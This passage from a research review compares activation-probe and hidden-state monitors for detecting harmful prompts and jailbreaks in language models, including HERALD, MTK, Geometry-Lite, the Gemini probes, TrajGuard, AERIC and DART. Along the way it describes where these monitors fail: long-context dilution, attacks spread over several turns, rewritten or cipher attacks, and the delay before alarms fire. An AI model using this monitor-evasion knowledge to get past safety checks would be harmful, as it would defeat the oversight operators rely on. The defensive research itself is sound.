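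All these measures are calculated from the same five scores, so they add no information to the full profile and can only make a pattern easier for a small classifier to learn. A monitor that combines layers by a weighted sum, as Liu and colleagues describe for Sentinel, can already measure total rise, but not path length, curvature or the first layer above a threshold, which are not weighted sums. A fair test of the path therefore compares it with a monitor that receives every layer's score, not just with one that receives only the last layer's score.

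### HERALD and its seven features

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, report that harmful prompts score higher and higher along a harm direction as depth increases, while the scores of harmless prompts stay flat or go up and down. Their detector, HERALD, computes an LDA direction v(l) for each layer and takes its cosine with the hidden state of the last prompt token:

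p(l) = (h(l) · v(l)) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖v(l)‖)

HERALD then reduces the profile to seven numbers: the final score, the average, the total rise, the curvature, the share of steps that go up, the first layer whose score exceeds a threshold (the onset layer), and the score at that layer. A neural network with 288 parameters converts these numbers into a probability of harm. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the stored directions take up 262 kilobytes.

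The researchers trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a public collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a precision of 90 per cent and a true positive rate of 80 per cent give 84.7. The table gives the average F1 for several versions of the detector:

| What the classifier receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
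|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Every layer's score | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| Every layer's score, read in order by a recurrent network | 85.7 | 85.3 | 88.9 |
| All seven features | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The seven features improve on the final score by 1.5 to 1.9 points, but part of that gain comes from layers that are better than the last one. Compared with the best single layer, the gain is 0.8 to 1.3 points.

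The seven features also beat a network that receives every layer's score, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. This comparison is more relevant, but the paper limits that network to 288 parameters as well. Because it has 32 inputs instead of seven, it can have only about eight hidden units, while HERALD has 32. The lead shrinks to between 0.4 and 1.0 points against a recurrent network with about 900 parameters that processes the scores in order.

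Results from a much simpler variant suggest that the path matters even less. This variant uses only the highest score at any layer, so it ignores the order of the layers. On WildGuardMix with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 85.9, which is 0.4 points below the full detector. When the researchers appended 200 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts, it scored 83.8, compared with 81.5 for the full detector.

Mohammad and Bayazıt consider the onset layer the most valuable feature, but their figures for its value are inconsistent. Adding it last raised the average F1 by 0.2 points in all three models, while removing it from the full set lowered F1 by 0.9 points. These two changes should be almost the same size, but they differ by 0.7 points, about half the whole gain over the final score.

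As in the tests of multi-layer prototypes, the average F1 can be high even for a poor detector. With random directions, which contain nothing learned about harm, the detector scored between 76.9 and 79.9. These figures are probably ordinary F1, although the paper describes them as macro F1, which would penalise a monitor that flags everything. HERALD scores between 95.9 and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts, and macro F1 could not exceed 50 there unless the monitor made no mistakes.

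This matters for WildJailbreak, the benchmark the paper uses to claim an advantage on jailbreaks. Its standard test set has so few harmless prompts that flagging every prompt gives an ordinary F1 of 95.0. HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2, but 94.3 with Mistral and 92.1 with Qwen3-8B. The best of four text monitors, which the paper does not name, scored 96.9. HERALD beat that score with only one of the four models, although the paper claims it did so with all four.

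HERALD does worst on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. With OLMo2, it scored 74.6 on the first and 73.1 on the second, 4.3 and 8.4 points below the best text monitor. With the other three models, it was 11 to 16 points behind. The researchers suspect that these benchmarks contain many harms that depend on context and that WildGuardMix represents their style poorly. On ordinary tasks, HERALD wrongly flagged 1.1 to 1.4 per cent of harmless prompts on average, and up to 6 per cent in the worst of seven sets.

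The profiles differ between kinds of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score of a jailbreak crossed the threshold at layer 7 on average and rose in 83 per cent of the steps between layers. Direct harmful requests crossed it at layer 14. Prompts with social stereotypes crossed it at layer 19, and their scores rose in only 58 per cent of steps. The scores of harmless prompts rose in 49 per cent of steps, which is close to chance. An operator could use such profiles to sort alarms by type, even if they did not improve detection.

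The explanation for the jailbreak profile is less convincing. According to Mohammad and Bayazıt, the score rises because a jailbreak's early tokens don't show its intent, which becomes clear only gradually. But a token's position in the prompt is separate from a layer's depth. HERALD reads the last token, which can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer on. If the intent of jailbreaks stayed hidden until the later layers, they should also cross the threshold late, but they cross it earliest of all. The format of jailbreaks, such as long role-play instructions, might explain the early onset just as well.

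### The ranks of harmless neighbours

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, follows a prompt's neighbours instead of its score along a direction. It works in four steps:

1. Store the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts at every layer.
2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt.
3. Average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.
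4. Pass the list of averages, one per layer, to an outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts.

If the ten nearest neighbours are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If all 800 malicious prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average is 805.5. The outlier detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a random layer and splits the prompts at a random rank. An unusual prompt tends to end up alone after a few splits, so the number of splits serves as an anomaly score.

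The researchers tested MTK on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten jailbreak methods that did not take the detector into account. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.923 on Vicuna-7B to 0.953 on Mistral-7B. MTK beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, which is useful when new ones appear faster than people can label them. With images added to the reference bank, it reached average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.924 on two models that process both text and images.

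On Llama2-7B, MTK detected 95 per cent of jailbreaks and flagged only 2 per cent of pseudo-malicious prompts, but this result covers a single attack, GCG, which appends an optimised suffix to the request. In a separate test of the same attack, MTK detected 93 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, 74 per cent at 1 per cent and 19 per cent at 0.1 per cent.

The 2 per cent also depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. The reference bank contained 200 pseudo-malicious prompts from the same benchmark as the test, and the researchers excluded test prompts that the model refused. An operator who wants to reduce over-refusal would be especially interested in those refused prompts. Including prompts from the same benchmark does not explain the whole result, though. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, the detectors raised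 fewer false alarms, but all except one also caught fewer jailbreaks.

The harmful prompts also overlap somewhat, because the jailbreaks start from requests in the AdvBench collection, which supplied 100 of the malicious reference prompts. If the bank contains the request behind a jailbreak, or a close variant, the jailbreak is more likely to land near a malicious neighbour. The choice of bank also affects detection performance. The average AUROC over three attacks fell from 0.938 to 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind instead of 800, and was 0.880 with banks drawn from other collections.

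These results do not show that change with depth is what identifies a jailbreak. The isolation forest treats the layers as separate columns and has no information about which ones are adjacent, so it would work just as well if the layers were reordered in the same way for every prompt. It could still detect an unusual combination of ranks, but it can equally flag a prompt for lying far from harmless prompts at several layers. MTK therefore supports reading many layers but does not establish whether their order adds evidence.

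### Level and change in Geometry-Lite

Sim and Park (2026) measured level and change separately in *Geometry-Lite*. They used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, they scored the last prompt token with three readouts: the distances to the two class means, the distances to the nearest neighbours in each class, and logistic regression. They call this score a margin, and a positive margin means that the prompt lies on the safe side of the boundary.

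Each readout produces a profile, which the researchers summarise by 13 features in three groups. Take a prompt with the margins 2, 1, −1, −3 and −2:

- **Level** covers the position relative to the boundary. The final margin is −2, the lowest is −3, three of the five layers are on the unsafe side, and the negative margins add up to −6.
- **Change** is the total movement towards the unsafe side, here 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A second feature covers only the last third of the layers.
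- **Shape** includes the first layer on the unsafe side (the third), the path length (6) and how direct the path is. The prompt ends 4 units from where it began after moving 6, so its directness is 0.67.

Logistic regression combines the 39 features. The researchers then repeated the training with only some of the groups. They also tested each version on benchmarks that it had not trained on, three of which they had classed as hard beforehand. The table gives the average AUROC:

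| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks | Hard unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.690 |
| Level only | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Level and change | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.823 |
| All | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

Change alone reaches 0.900, so it contains information about harm. But almost all of this information is already in the level, because a prompt that moves far towards the unsafe side usually ends up there, and the level features record where it ends up.

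The individual predictions also show little gain from adding the change and shape features to the level features. The researchers made 23,481 predictions across nine models and three random splits of the data. Adding the features corrected 108 predictions and made 62 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 46, or fewer than two prompts per test set of about 870. On the hard unseen benchmarks, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, adding change raised the true positive rate from 29.8 to 30.4 per cent, and adding shape as well lowered it to 29.1 per cent.

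Sim and Park count the net change from the first layer to the last as a level feature, whereas HERALD counts it as a path feature, called total rise. The 0.954 therefore does not come from level alone, which weakens the comparison. Repeating the test with this feature in the path group would show how much the result depends on it. The experiment is still good evidence that up-and-down movement, path length and the point of crossing add very little once the other features are available.

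On familiar benchmarks, the researchers also found that a typical late step from one layer to the next separated the classes only 4.7 per cent as well as the margin did. This figure understates how well change separates the classes, because many small steps in the same direction add up to a large movement, as the AUROC of 0.900 for accumulated change shows.

HERALD and Geometry-Lite conflict less than their conclusions suggest. HERALD's baseline uses only the final score, so its gain includes the benefit of using all the other layers. Geometry-Lite's baseline already describes the level throughout the model, which leaves much less for the path to add. A HERALD variant that takes the highest score across layers recovers most of the performance without using their order, which fits this explanation.

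### Several layers without the path

Combining layers helps even if the path across them adds little. In Sim and Park's tests, the best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.955 for Geometry-Lite. A plain weighted sum of every layer's logistic-regression score reached 0.954 without any features for change or shape.

The difference in AUROC is small, but it is larger at the low false positive rates that an operator would choose:

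| False positive rate | Best single layer | Weighted sum of layers | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 34.1 per cent | 38.5 per cent | 40.9 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 56.4 per cent | 64.1 per cent | 64.3 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 68.6 per cent | 74.7 per cent | 75.0 per cent |

The figures are true positive rates, so at a false positive rate of 3 per cent, Geometry-Lite would catch 79 more out of 1,000 harmful prompts than the single-layer probe. The researchers chose the probe's layer on separate validation data, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the last layer. Geometry-Lite also does better on the three hard benchmarks when the training data includes them, raising the true positive rate from 43.5 to 48.4 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

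However, reading many layers does not help if the readout is poor. A weighted sum of scores along the difference between class means reached only 0.911, less than the best single layer. This agrees with Chrabąszcz and colleagues' results for multi-layer prototypes.

The ranking changes when the prompts come from an unfamiliar benchmark. Sim and Park held out each of the seven benchmarks in turn and trained on the other six. The weighted sums of class-mean scores and logistic-regression scores now both averaged 0.889, compared with 0.842 for the best single layer. On the three hard benchmarks, the distance to the class means alone had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.821 for all 39 features together. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the distance alone caught 37.5 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 29.1 per cent for all 39 features.

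The likely reason is that the fitted boundaries rely partly on accidental differences between the training prompts. On the hard benchmarks, logistic regression kept only 31 per cent of its training separation, while the distance to the class means kept 95 per cent of a much smaller separation. Class means are not always better. Their weighted sum scored clearly higher on ToxicChat (0.877 compared with 0.799) but lower on WildJailbreak (0.920 compared with 0.965).

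This result doesn't fit well with the other evidence on readouts. In HERALD, LDA beat the plain difference between class means by 0.5 to 0.8 points of F1 on largely unfamiliar benchmarks, and Chrabąszcz's group gained more by accounting for the spread within each class. Both methods account for that spread with a formula that stabilises or shares the covariance estimate, rather than searching for the best boundary at each layer. That may make them less likely to pick up accidental differences, but nobody has compared all of these readouts on the same data. A builder who expects unfamiliar inputs should test a simple class-mean readout, even if a fitted one performs better on the data at hand.

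### Truth as a Trajectory

Scores along one direction could miss changes that occur elsewhere in the hidden state. Truth as a Trajectory, a method from 2026 that Sim and Park include as a baseline, therefore uses the full displacement vector between neighbouring layers:

δ(l) = h(l) − h(l−1)

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the displacements and predicts whether the prompt is harmful. Sim and Park adapted the method to read only the last prompt token, layer by layer. Their version reached an average AUROC of 0.945 on familiar benchmarks, slightly above the best single layer (0.941) and below the weighted sum of layers (0.954). On unseen benchmarks it reached 0.897, almost the same as Geometry-Lite's 0.898.

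The second result shows that displacements can work well on new data, but the LSTM does not isolate change from level. The displacements across all layers add up to the last hidden state minus the first, so a network that reads all of them can recover most of the final position, except what was already present at the first layer. Every model used the same settings, so further tuning might improve the result. So far, even the full displacements provide no clear evidence that a monitor gains anything from change that it could not get from level.

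### Rising scores and drifting neighbours

The studies' findings also differ on the path a harmful prompt takes across layers. According to Mohammad and Bayazıt, harmful prompts' scores rise with depth, most consistently for jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues report that prompts made with AutoDAN, a jailbreak method, lay closer to malicious reference prompts around layers 16 to 20, then moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. In Sim and Park's example, harmful prompts crossed to the unsafe side early and stayed there.

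Differences between the models are unlikely to explain all of these discrepancies. HERALD and MTK were both tested on versions of Mistral-7B and on closely related Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Geometry-Lite reports the flat profile for Llama-3.1-8B, the same model for which HERALD reports a steady rise.

The difference in prompts is a more plausible explanation. Mohammad and Bayazıt label prompts as harmful by their content, whether or not the model answers them. One of their experiments used 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. Removing the harm direction at the layer with the steepest rise cut Llama's refusals from 94.5 to 61.0 per cent, while removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 left them at 88 per cent or more. The direction evidently influences refusal most in the middle layers. But these were failed jailbreaks, whereas Zhang and colleagues base their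 account on successful ones, which the model treats as acceptable by the end. The harm signal could therefore keep rising for failed jailbreaks and fall for successful ones.

The difference between the readouts could also produce both patterns, even on the same prompts. HERALD fits a new direction at each layer to separate harmful prompts, including adversarial ones, from harmless ones. MTK compares entire hidden states, so the neighbours it finds depend on whatever varies most, such as the format of the prompt or whether the model is about to refuse.

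Suppose a late hidden state had only two numbers, the first representing the coming refusal and the second representing harmfulness. A harmless prompt is at (0, 0), a plain harmful request at (5, 1) and a successful jailbreak at (0.5, 1). The jailbreak's nearest neighbour is the harmless prompt, at a distance of 1.1, compared with 4.5 for the harmful request. But the jailbreak and the harmful request score equally high on a direction along the second number. HERALD's rise and MTK's drift would both be correct in this example. Zhao and colleagues' finding that hidden states at the end of the prompt group by the model's behaviour makes the example realistic but does not prove that this happened.

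A profile can also rise because the scale changes between layers. Each layer in HERALD has its own direction, and the share of the hidden state that lies along it may grow with depth even if the prompt's position relative to other prompts stays the same. Ranks avoid this problem, but they don't show how far away a neighbour is. The paper's mathematical argument for the rise is circular, because it assumes that the expected scores of harmful prompts increase with depth.

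Hoffend's measurements on Llama-3.1-70B seem to support the claim of drift. Hoffend measured how far a harmful version of a prompt and a harmless paraphrase each lay from the original, then compared the two distances. With plain harmful requests, the difference between them peaked at layers 75 to 77 of 80 and fell by only 6 to 13 per cent by the final layer. With jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51 per cent.

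However, at least some of these comparisons do not isolate harm. In one example, the original prompt already asks how to break into a car, and the jailbreak only adds a fake system message before the same question, so the distance between the two measures the effect of the message. Hoffend acknowledges that the study has no harmless requests in a jailbreak format, so the late fall may reflect the format alone.

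### A test that would decide

To compare the two readouts, researchers would run the same prompts through the same models and apply both readouts to the same token. The prompts would include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that the model answers, jailbreaks it refuses, ordinary requests, pseudo-malicious requests, and harmless requests in a jailbreak format. To make the layers comparable, researchers would express each score relative to the average and spread of scores for ordinary requests at that layer.

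If the readout explains the conflict, successful jailbreaks will rise along the harm direction while their neighbours become more harmless. If the outcome of the attack explains it, refused jailbreaks will stay on the harmful side under both readouts and answered ones will move away. If harmless requests in a jailbreak format follow the same path as real jailbreaks, the path reflects the format and would cause false alarms.

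Testing whether the path improves detection would require a further comparison between three classifiers of equal size. The first would receive every layer's score. The second would also receive path features, including total rise. The third would receive path features computed after shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt, which destroys the order but keeps the scores. The second classifier would have to beat both others at a low false positive rate, on attacks and benchmarks missing from its training data. Until it does, builders have good reason to combine several layers but little reason to add a model of their order.

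## Monitoring while the answer is being written

Most of the monitors described so far read a single token, usually the last one of the prompt. They could also follow the hidden states from token to token as the model writes its answer. Let h(l, t) be the hidden state of token t after layer l. These states form a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. The columns for the prompt are complete before the model writes anything, and each token of the answer adds another column.

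A monitor can move through this grid by following one token up through the layers or by staying at one layer and moving from token to token. All the states for one token come from the same text, so moving up through the layers adds no new text. Moving to later tokens can add new information, such as a follow-up request, a web page that an agent has opened, or the first concrete instruction in an answer. Tracking change across tokens may therefore be useful even though the evidence for tracking it across layers is weak.

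The monitors in this section use the two directions as follows:

| Monitor | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | one | the prompt |
| Gemini probes | one, in the middle | the prompt |
| TrajGuard | eight, averaged | the answer |
| AERIC | one, the eighth from the end | the answer, compared with the prompt |
| DART | one | the last token of each new piece of context |

None of them measures how a score changes with depth. TrajGuard comes closest to monitoring many layers, but it averages them, so their order doesn't affect the result.

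### Pooling scores over tokens

A readout that scores every token leaves the monitor with thousands of scores for one text. Pooling turns them into a single score. Suppose token t has the score s(t) and the text has T tokens. The common methods are:

- **Mean:** (s(1) + … + s(T)) / T.
- **Last token:** s(T).
- **Exponential moving average (EMA):** e(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) e(t − 1), starting from e(0) = 0. The final score is the largest e(t).
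- **Maximum of rolling means:** m(t) = (s(t − w + 1) + … + s(t)) / w, the average over a window of w tokens. The final score is the largest m(t).
- **Attention:** a(1) s(1) + … + a(T) s(T), where a(t) = e^(q · h(t)) / (e^(q · h(1)) + … + e^(q · h(T))). Training learns the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets.

Suppose a readout gives harmless tokens 0.1 and harmful ones 0.9. A short text has 20 tokens, and the first ten are harmful. A long text has 1,000 tokens, with the same ten in the middle. A third text also has 1,000 tokens and is harmless, but one of them scores 0.9 by accident. With α = 0.5, a window of ten tokens, and an attention probe that gives high-scoring tokens 20 times the weight of the others, the pooled scores are:

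| Pooling | Short harmful text | Long harmful text | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Last token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| EMA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Highest single token | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the mean and the attention probe catch the harmful passage in the short text but miss it in the long one. The rolling maximum catches it in both and is not triggered by the accidental score. The example understates how useful the last token's score can be, because that token can collect information from the whole text through the model's own attention and may therefore score higher than its neighbours.

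A maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose one in 100,000 harmless windows exceeds the threshold, and the windows are independent. A harmless text with 1,000 windows then has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, and one with 100,000 windows has a 63 per cent chance.

The best method also depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced the maximum of rolling means for probes, found that it did worse overall than attention or the mean. Whether a conversation has high stakes often depends on all of it, so averaging loses little. Their maximum-based probes nearly matched the others on one set of medical records, where a few words may have decided the label. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports a similar split for texts about companies'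 conduct, with the last token working best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content. Scoring each token before averaging also makes it possible to see which tokens raised the score, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows in heatmaps.

### Anthropic's first pooling designs

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of pooling on a model from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 human-written attacks that had drawn harmful answers from other Claude models.

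The first probe used the mean over all prompt tokens. The second was trained the same way but used an EMA with α = 0.5 when scoring new prompts. For the third, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information and read the last token of that question, where the model would be more likely to gather the relevant information.

The researchers compared the probes with separate text classifiers of different sizes, only at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needed about 0.6 per cent of the main model's computation. The EMA probe and the probe with the appended question both beat a classifier that needed 2 per cent, but not one that needed 9 per cent. The mean and EMA probes differed only in how they pooled the scores of a new prompt, so pooling explains the gap between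 them. The mean probe's direction was adequate, but averaging over long prompts diluted its signal.

The appended question adds about 3 per cent to the cost of running the model, compared with a nominal 0.1 per cent for the EMA probe. That makes the EMA probe a good first filter. If it passes a share f of harmless prompts to an expensive classifier, the total cost per harmless prompt is

cost = cost of probe + f × cost of classifier

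With f = 0.05 and a classifier as large as the main model, monitoring uses 5.1 per cent of the compute that the classifier alone would use. In the tests, such a combination cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss in detection.

In early experiments from the same study, linear probes also performed about equally well up to the last layer. This contrasts with reports that signs of harm fade in late layers, though the experiments covered only one model and one subject. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who do.

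### The Gemini probes and million-token prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind met the dilution problem on a much larger scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. These long prompts combined whole code repositories with a harmful request, placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 90-token request makes up one ten-thousandth of the text.

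The table gives error rates in per cent. The rewritten attacks are short harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| EMA probe | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
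| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

The attention probe missed 88 per cent of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. The researchers attribute its failure to "overtriggering on long contexts", but that would have caused too many false alarms. Dilution explains the failure better. In training, the probe only had to give harmful tokens enough weight to outweigh a few thousand others. In a long attack, hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful ones, as in the example above.

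The rolling attention probe, which the group selected for further experiments, combines two of the pooling methods. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

m(t) = (a(t − 9) s(t − 9) + … + a(t) s(t)) / (a(t − 9) + … + a(t))

By default, ten sets of attention weights do this in parallel. Tokens outside the window don't affect its score, so the harmful passage in the example would score 0.90 in a text of any length. The same probe was trained only on short prompts, but it missed just 3 per cent of the long attacks.

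Taking a maximum did not always work. A simpler design adds up the highest token score from each of several heads, each with its own direction. With 20 heads, one version caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts, because taking a maximum over many tokens creates false alarms. The EMA probe had the same problem to a lesser degree, and it also flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

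Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but the hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. In an automated search, a language model repeatedly rewrote an attention probe's code, producing about 2,500 designs. The best ones also relied on maxima and performed about as well as the rolling attention probe.

The weighted error in the last column hides some of these differences. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real prompts are harmless. The plain attention probe therefore has a low weighted error of 3.5 per cent, although it is almost useless against long attacks. The selected probe also has serious gaps, missing 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of the rewritten ones. When the group used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain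 8 per cent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was slightly lower than with Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges for the error overlap, so the evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for the lower error.

Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini, but they do not say which design Google uses. They also did not compare their probes with ones that read every layer, such as Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers++.

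All the Gemini tests cover prompts, but the probes could also run while the model writes. An attention probe might seem to need a new calculation over the whole text for every token. The group shows that it only has to keep two numbers for each set of weights, the current average A and the sum of weights Z. When a new token arrives with the weight e^z, where z = q · h, and the score s, the update is

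Z′ = Z + e^z

A′ = A + (e^z / Z′)(s − A)

This formula also shows why a late harmful passage hardly changes the result. After 990 harmless tokens of weight 1, a harmful token of weight 20 moves the average only 2 per cent of the way towards its own score.

### TrajGuard

A jailbreak can disguise a request, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful content. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed Sentinel) builds on this idea. The hidden states of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of harmless prompts in the paper's measurements, but they moved towards those of openly malicious requests as the model wrote its answer. This happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B and took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

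To set up the monitor, the researchers collected the hidden states of 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. They reduced each state to 64 numbers and computed a mean and a covariance matrix for each class at eight chosen layers. These are the reference regions. While the model writes, TrajGuard repeats the following steps for each token:

1. At each of the eight layers, subtract the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious mean from the distance to the harmless mean. A positive result means that the state is closer to the malicious region.
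2. Average these differences over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers.
3. Smooth the result with an EMA that gives the newest value a weight of 0.2.
4. If the smoothed score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the answer and run a second check.

For the second check, the same language model receives the request and the unfinished answer and must reply "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". If it replies "UNSAFE", the answer stops. Otherwise, the monitor resets its score to zero and the model continues writing.

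The paper reports a detection rate of 95 per cent across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This figure is 100 per cent minus the average attack success rate with TrajGuard, which was about 5 per cent, so it is not a true positive rate. Only about 65 per cent of the attacks succeeded without a defence, so TrajGuard prevented roughly 92 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The larger Qwen3-32B also had an attack success rate of about 5 per cent with TrajGuard, but the paper does not give that model's rate without a defence.

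The strongest competitor, the text monitor Qwen3Guard, reduced the attack success rate to 8 per cent although it read only the prompts. The comparison would have been fairer if Qwen3Guard had also read the answers. TrajGuard only reduced the success rate of attacks written in cipher from 29 to 14 per cent, although the paper presents handling these attacks as a particular strength. The reason it gives is that the model has to decode the request before it can answer.

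The second check greatly reduces false alarms. With it, TrajGuard blocked no ordinary requests and an additional 1.5 per cent of harmless requests that look dangerous. Without it, when every alarm from the hidden states stopped the answer, the false positive rate on harmless requests was 18.4 per cent. The check ran on average 0.06 times per ordinary request but 0.47 times per harmless request that looked dangerous, so monitoring hidden states alone often fails to distinguish harm from alarming vocabulary.

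TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna-7B, compared with about 40 for the text monitors. In a separate test, the hidden-state calculation alone added 0.8 milliseconds per answer, and the full system added 190. A version that ran the second check every 40 tokens without reading hidden states added 750 and had the same false positive rate as the full system. The researchers do not report how many attacks that version stopped, so the test shows that reading hidden states saves time, but not that it catches anything the second check would miss.

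The monitor stopped most attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, and those that nest one fictional scene inside another after about 86. An operator who streams answers would therefore have to delay some text to keep the user from seeing the beginning of a harmful answer. Requiring more high scores in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. On Vicuna-7B, raising an alarm after a single high score led to an attack success rate of 2 per cent and 8.9 per cent additional false positives. Requiring five in a row raised the attack success rate to 10 per cent and reduced the additional false positives to 0.8 per cent. Answers were limited to 128 tokens, so the tests did not cover cases where a model writes several harmless paragraphs before the dangerous part.

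### AERIC

Some harmful answers never contain an openly dangerous passage. A reply may sound supportive throughout and still encourage someone to stop taking necessary medication. *AERIC* (2026) introduces a monitor that is meant to anticipate such answers. It combines three linear scores from one layer:

g(t) = f(t) − α c(t) + β r(t)

- The first score, f, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. Its training data mark where the harm starts, and a token counts as positive if that point is at most a fixed number of tokens ahead.
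- The second score, c, measures signs of safe and supportive help. It lowers the total, so that an emotional but appropriate answer does not raise an alarm.
- The third score, r, measures how far the hidden state has moved from a summary of the prompt in an unsafe direction. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

An exponential moving average smooths the total, giving the newest token a weight of 0.3. The three scores use only 387 trained parameters. The monitor slowed Qwen3-8B by 2.3 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text monitor that reads answers token by token.

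On DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which harm depends on context, AERIC with Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On a set of harmful and harmless advice, AERIC reached 0.858 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. Most of AERIC's success on advice came from recognising safe help, which raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.843. The version that used only the forecast performed worst.

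These results use the score at the end of the answer, so they do not test anticipation. In a second experiment, which measured timing, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B 320 openly harmful requests. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64 per cent of them, and Qwen3Guard-Stream did so for 11 per cent. However, AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10 per cent of harmless calibration examples, while the text monitors used their built-in decisions. The researchers also counted alarms on refusals, where a text monitor would be right not to raise one.

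AERIC raised nearly 90% of these alarms within the first eight tokens. The hidden states mostly reflect the request that early in an answer, so a probe on the prompt might have caught many of the same cases. To show that AERIC anticipates harm, researchers would need to test it on answers that start out harmless and turn harmful later, and measure how long before that point it raises the alarm.

### Conversations and agents

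An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. It might first collect the passwords for several databases, which an administrator could reasonably request, and later send them to a stranger. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DART, a monitor that measures how each new piece of context shifts the agent's hidden state. Each piece consists of a user's message or a tool's result, together with whatever the agent wrote just before it.

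DART reads the last token at one fixed layer. Let h(0) be the hidden state after the system prompt and h(i) the state after the i-th piece of context. With a safety direction u, the shift and the running total are

r(i) = (h(i) − h(i − 1)) · u

A(n) = r(1) + … + r(n) = (h(n) − h(0)) · u

DART raises an alarm when A(n) exceeds a threshold. It tracks change over the context rather than across layers, so its results cannot support monitoring the path across layers.

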